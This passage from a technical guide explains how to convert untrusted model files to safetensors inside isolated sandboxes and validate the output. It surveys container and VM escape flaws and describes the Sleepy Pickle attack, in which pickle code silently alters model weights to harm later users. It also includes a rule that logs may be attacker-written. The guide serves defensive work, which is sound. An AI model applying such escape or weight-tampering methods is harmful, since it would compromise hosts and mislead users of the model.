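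### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The strength of these settings depends on what separates the converter from the host. Programs use system calls to the kernel to open files, request memory or send data. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel handles those calls.

Programs in an ordinary container run directly on the host's kernel, which hides other programs from them and limits their resources. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of published studies, generally found that containers start quickly and run programs nearly as fast as they would run without a container. It also explains that a flaw in the kernel can expose every container on the machine, because they all share it.

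Such flaws were common in 2026. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. Kernel developers assign a number to almost any bug that might affect security, so most of these don't let an attacker escape a container, but an attacker needs only one that does. In September, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported public code that could give an attacker with access to a container full control of the host on Ubuntu 26.04, which had no fix at the time.

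Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts, the Sentry, which answers most system calls itself, and the Gofer, which handles files. Hostile code therefore mostly reaches gVisor's code instead of the host's kernel. Each call takes longer, and some programs fail because gVisor does not support every call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of full virtualisation because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system.

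A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps to separate it from the host. A program called a virtual machine monitor starts it and imitates devices such as disks. QEMU, the best-known monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in version 4.2, according to *Firecracker*, the paper that introduced Amazon's much smaller alternative. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines, called microVMs, and imitates only a few devices for them, so an attacker has less code to search for flaws. The paper reports that each container needs less than 5 MB of extra memory with a minimal kernel. Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine, so a Kubernetes cluster can use virtual machines without changing how people package their software.

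| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM | Virtual machine with QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that hostile code reaches first | The host's | gVisor's | Its own | Its own |
| Extra cost | Very little | Slower system calls | Under 5 MB of memory | More memory, slower start |
| GPU support | Yes | Selected NVIDIA models and drivers | None in version 1.16.0 | Yes, by handing over a whole GPU |

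For Firecracker, the GPU row is current as of June 2026. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) notes that Firecracker leaves out GPU support to save memory and start-up time, and the release notes for version 1.16.0, from June 2026, list none. That month, Firecracker developers were considering a change that would add basic support for giving a guest, the system inside the virtual machine, direct use of a PCIe device. GPUs usually connect over PCIe, so a later release may support them.

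Sources disagree about GPUs in gVisor. gVisor's *GPU Support* says that it runs most programs written for NVIDIA's CUDA software, with negligible slowdown. Landon Clipp, who built a platform for renting out GPU containers, says in KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026) that gVisor doesn't work for GPU workloads. Both note that NVIDIA can change its driver's interface with any release, so gVisor has to add support for each driver version. That may be acceptable on Google's cloud, whose drivers gVisor follows, but it is a serious problem for a company that chooses its own hardware. gVisor also passes supported requests straight to NVIDIA's driver, so it gives much less protection against flaws in that driver.

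Clipp chose Kata with QEMU instead. Virtual machines with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to start, but he reduced this to minutes. According to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, every program on the host must release a GPU before a virtual machine can use it.

Most conversion jobs can run without a GPU. Rewriting a pickle file as safetensors is mainly copying, and simple quantisation runs well enough on a CPU. Some quantisation methods need a GPU to finish in reasonable time because they run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. These can run as a second job on the checked safetensors copy, so that no pickle instructions run on a machine with access to a GPU driver.

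Start-up time and memory also matter less here than for most sandbox users, who start thousands of short programs. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) reports that a pod took 8.85 seconds to start and used an extra 2,075 MB of memory under Confidential Containers, a heavy design that runs each pod in its own encrypted virtual machine. That start-up time adds about 1.5% to a ten-minute conversion. An organisation converting a few models a week should therefore choose the strongest isolation it can operate, which means a virtual machine.

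A virtual machine is not a perfect barrier either. In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in how the Linux kernel on the host handles network packets from its guests. The kernel checked a packet's header, let a later step overwrite part of it, and still relied on the first check. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), a guest read host memory in the hosting company Vercel's live sandboxes, but the researchers ran code on a host only in laboratory tests. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that those tests included an escape from Firecracker 1.16.1 running as root without its jailer, a companion program that restricts Firecracker. Production systems should use the jailer. AWS listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected,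 and fixing the flaw requires patching the host kernel and rebooting.

This case supports giving the converter no network device. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that an attacker triggers the flaw by sending malformed packets from inside the virtual machine, and a virtual machine without a network device can't send any.

The converter still needs its disks, and the code that handles them can also have flaws. Version 52 of Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor, fixed one in the part that completes disk requests (CVE-2026-45782). The processor features that virtual machines rely on are a third route. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. It is a particular threat where guests can start their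 own virtual machines (nested virtualization). A converter doesn't need to do that, so its host should have nested virtualization turned off.

### Why checks must run outside the converter

Hostile code in HiddenLayer's model could switch off the conversion script's 1% limit on differences in file size. No check in the same program could have worked, however carefully written, because the hostile code ran first and had full control of it.

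The same applies to everything else the converter's environment produces. Hostile code can fake a success message, a log entry, a clean scan result or a hash of the output. HiddenLayer concludes that sandboxing is a good first step, but that untrusted code should not run in the same application that performs an important service. The validator should therefore start from a clean image in a separate environment, after the platform has destroyed the converter's environment. The program that starts the stages should act only on facts it can check directly, such as whether the job ended within its time limit. People or AI tools that read the converter's log to investigate a failure should treat it as text that an attacker may have written.

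The validator also has to read a file that hostile code may have produced, so it needs its own sandbox. Trail of Bits' audit of safetensors (2023) lists errors in the library's checks. The library did not compare the positions in the header with the amount of data in the file, and its calculation of a tensor's size could overflow. A 64-bit unsigned integer returns to zero after its largest value, so a tensor declared as 4,294,967,296 by 4,294,967,296 values would appear to have a size of zero. A validator that uses the current library and repeats the arithmetic in Python, whose integers do not overflow, avoids both problems.

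### Checking the file's structure

A language model of about 7 billion weights shows what the validator can check. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and an internal width of 4,096 values per token. Its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, is 11,008 values wide. These numbers appear in the configuration file and determine every tensor in the model. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, the sizes are:

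| Tensors | Number | Shape of each | Bytes each | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | 1 | 32,000 × 4,096 | 262,144,000 | 262,144,000 |
| Attention | 128 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Feed-forward | 96 | 4,096 × 11,008, in either order | 90,177,536 | 8,657,043,456 |
| Scaling | 65 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 532,480 |
| Output layer | 1 | 32,000 × 4,096 | 262,144,000 | 262,144,000 |
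| All | 291 | | | 13,476,831,232 |

The model has 6,738,415,616 weights, which people round to 7 billion, and its data takes up 13.48 GB.

The validator first reads the 8 bytes that give the header's length. A header entry for one tensor takes about 117 characters, so this model's 291 tensors need about 34 KB. The library accepts headers up to 100 MB, but the validator can set a limit of 1 MB for this model and refuse a longer header without reading it.

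Next it reads the header and refuses the file if a tensor name appears twice. For each tensor, it multiplies the dimensions by 2 bytes and checks that the result equals the distance between the tensor's start and end positions. The first tensor must start at byte 0 of the data, each later one must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at byte 13,476,831,232. The file's total length must be exactly that number of bytes plus the header and the 8 bytes before it. The 1% tolerance in Hugging Face's script would have allowed a difference of about 135 MB, enough for four extra attention tensors.

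The validator then compares the tensor names and shapes with a list of what the architecture should contain. The organisation's own copy of Transformers can produce this list, with the remote-code setting off, by using the configuration to build a model that has shapes but no weights. All 291 names should match. A person should review any difference before the model goes further, though a missing or extra tensor is not necessarily an attack, since older checkpoints sometimes include small tensors that the library can recalculate.

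The number type needs its own check. Two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, divide their bits differently between range and precision. If a converter labels one as the other, the file will have the right length, names and shapes, but almost every weight will have the wrong value.

Large models often come in several files with an index that lists which tensor is in which file. The validator applies the same checks to each file, adds up the totals, and confirms that each tensor name appears in only one file.

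### Comparing the weights with the original

A file can pass all these checks even if its weights are entirely different from the original model's. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in a pickle file attacks the model instead of the computer. The code changes the model as it loads, to harm the people who later use it. Isolation does not prevent this, because the code needs no network access or password. The converter would write the changed model to disk as if it were the original.

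The validator can often detect the change by comparing the numbers, without unpickling anything. PyTorch's usual ZIP archive keeps the pickle instructions in one entry and the numbers in separate entries, one for each block of data. The validator opens the archive, ignores the pickle entry, and hashes each block, then hashes each tensor in the safetensors file. If the converter only copied numbers, the model above gives 291 matching hashes from each file. Sleepy Pickle changes the weights only after Python has read them from the archive, so the hashes of the altered tensors would match nothing in the original.

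Comparing raw bytes works only if the file uses the ZIP layout, which PyTorch adopted in version 1.6, because older files store everything in one stream. The number type must also stay the same, and each tensor must fill its block of data in the normal order, since PyTorch allows a tensor to be a part or a rearranged view of a larger block. Some conversions to GGUF reorder the attention weights, so the raw bytes differ although nothing is wrong. When a condition fails, the validator has to reproduce the same rearrangement before it compares.

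Matching hashes also don't show that every block has the right name. All 128 attention tensors in the example have the same shape, so a converter could swap two of them without changing the set of hashes. The names are in the pickle entry, so the validator needs a program that reads the pickle instructions as data and never calls any functions they refer to. docs.rs' *pt-loader 0.1.1* documents a small Rust tool that interprets the pickle data itself this way, reads and hashes the blocks, and writes a safetensors file.

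A tool like this could also replace the converter's usual loading step, so that hostile instructions never run. The organisation should try this, or PyTorch's weights-only mode, before unrestricted loading. It should still isolate the conversion job, because a program that reads pickle data can have errors, and some old models will load only without restrictions.

A quantised model cannot be compared directly with the original. Reducing the example from 16 bits to about 4 means rounding nearly every weight, so the result has almost no bytes in common with the original. The organisation can reduce this problem by converting in two steps. The first job produces a 16-bit safetensors copy, which the validator compares with the original. The second job quantises that verified copy. Because the copy contains no pickle instructions, the attacker no longer has the easiest way to run code while the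 weights are changing.

The validator can also check the quantised file approximately. Suppose a group of weights has 16 permitted values from −0.08 to 0.07, in steps of 0.01. Correct rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so 0.0234 should become 0.02, and a result of 0.04 would show an error or tampering. The validator can convert the quantised weights back to ordinary numbers and check that each is within half a step of the original. Deliberate changes within that limit would pass, and with 6.7 billion weights, many small changes could together alter the model's behaviour. Running the quantisation twice on separate machines and comparing the hashes is a stronger test, as long as the method gives identical results each time.

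### What isolation leaves unsolved

An attacker who finds a new flaw in the sandbox can still escape to the host, and the extra layers have had flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports that Firecracker's jailer, which is meant to limit the damage after an escape, could overwrite files on the host. Separate nodes without credentials make an escape less useful, because the attacker would then need another flaw to reach anything valuable. Organisations can also stop converting models when a serious flaw is announced. The Linux developers merged the PwnEscape fix on 14 October 2026, according to Cybernews, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. Most businesses could postpone a model conversion for those two weeks, though few could shut down production.

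A backdoor in the original weights passes every check described here, because a correct copy includes it. Conversion also doesn't remove a model's need for custom code. If a model needs the publisher's Python to load, the converter can run that code safely in isolation and produce a clean safetensors file. But the production server, which has network access, credentials and customers' data, will need the same Python to use the file. Such a model still needs a code review or a native implementation.

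### Cost and delay

Most people convert a model by running a script on their own machine. This is quick, but it gives any hostile code in the file access to the developer's source code, cloud keys and browser sessions. A staged conversion takes longer because it makes eight passes through the data instead of two, counting every read and write. After the download, a script on a laptop reads 13.5 GB and writes 13.5 GB. In the staged design, the converter does the same, another job copies the result to the quarantine store, the validator reads both versions, and the publisher copies the approved file to the registry. At 200 MB per second, the laptop takes a little over two minutes and the staged job about nine. The store also has to hold about 40 GB temporarily, for the original, the quarantined copy and the published one.

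A company that converts 50 such models a year would therefore lose less than six hours a year to waiting. Building and maintaining the system takes far more time, because someone has to write the validator, update the host kernels, repeat the network test and investigate models that fail for harmless reasons. A company that already runs Kubernetes and has an intake service could perhaps build a first version in a few weeks. The work would not be justified for a company that converts only two models a year.

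A small organisation can get most of the protection by hand. It can rent a virtual machine in a cloud account that contains nothing else, give the machine no access to other services, and download the model. Before opening any file, someone disconnects the machine from the network and then does the conversion through the provider's console. Afterwards, they attach the output disk to a second temporary machine, check the file there, and delete both machines. The whole process might take an hour. Someone else should approve the model, because the person who converted it is likely to want it to pass after putting in that work.
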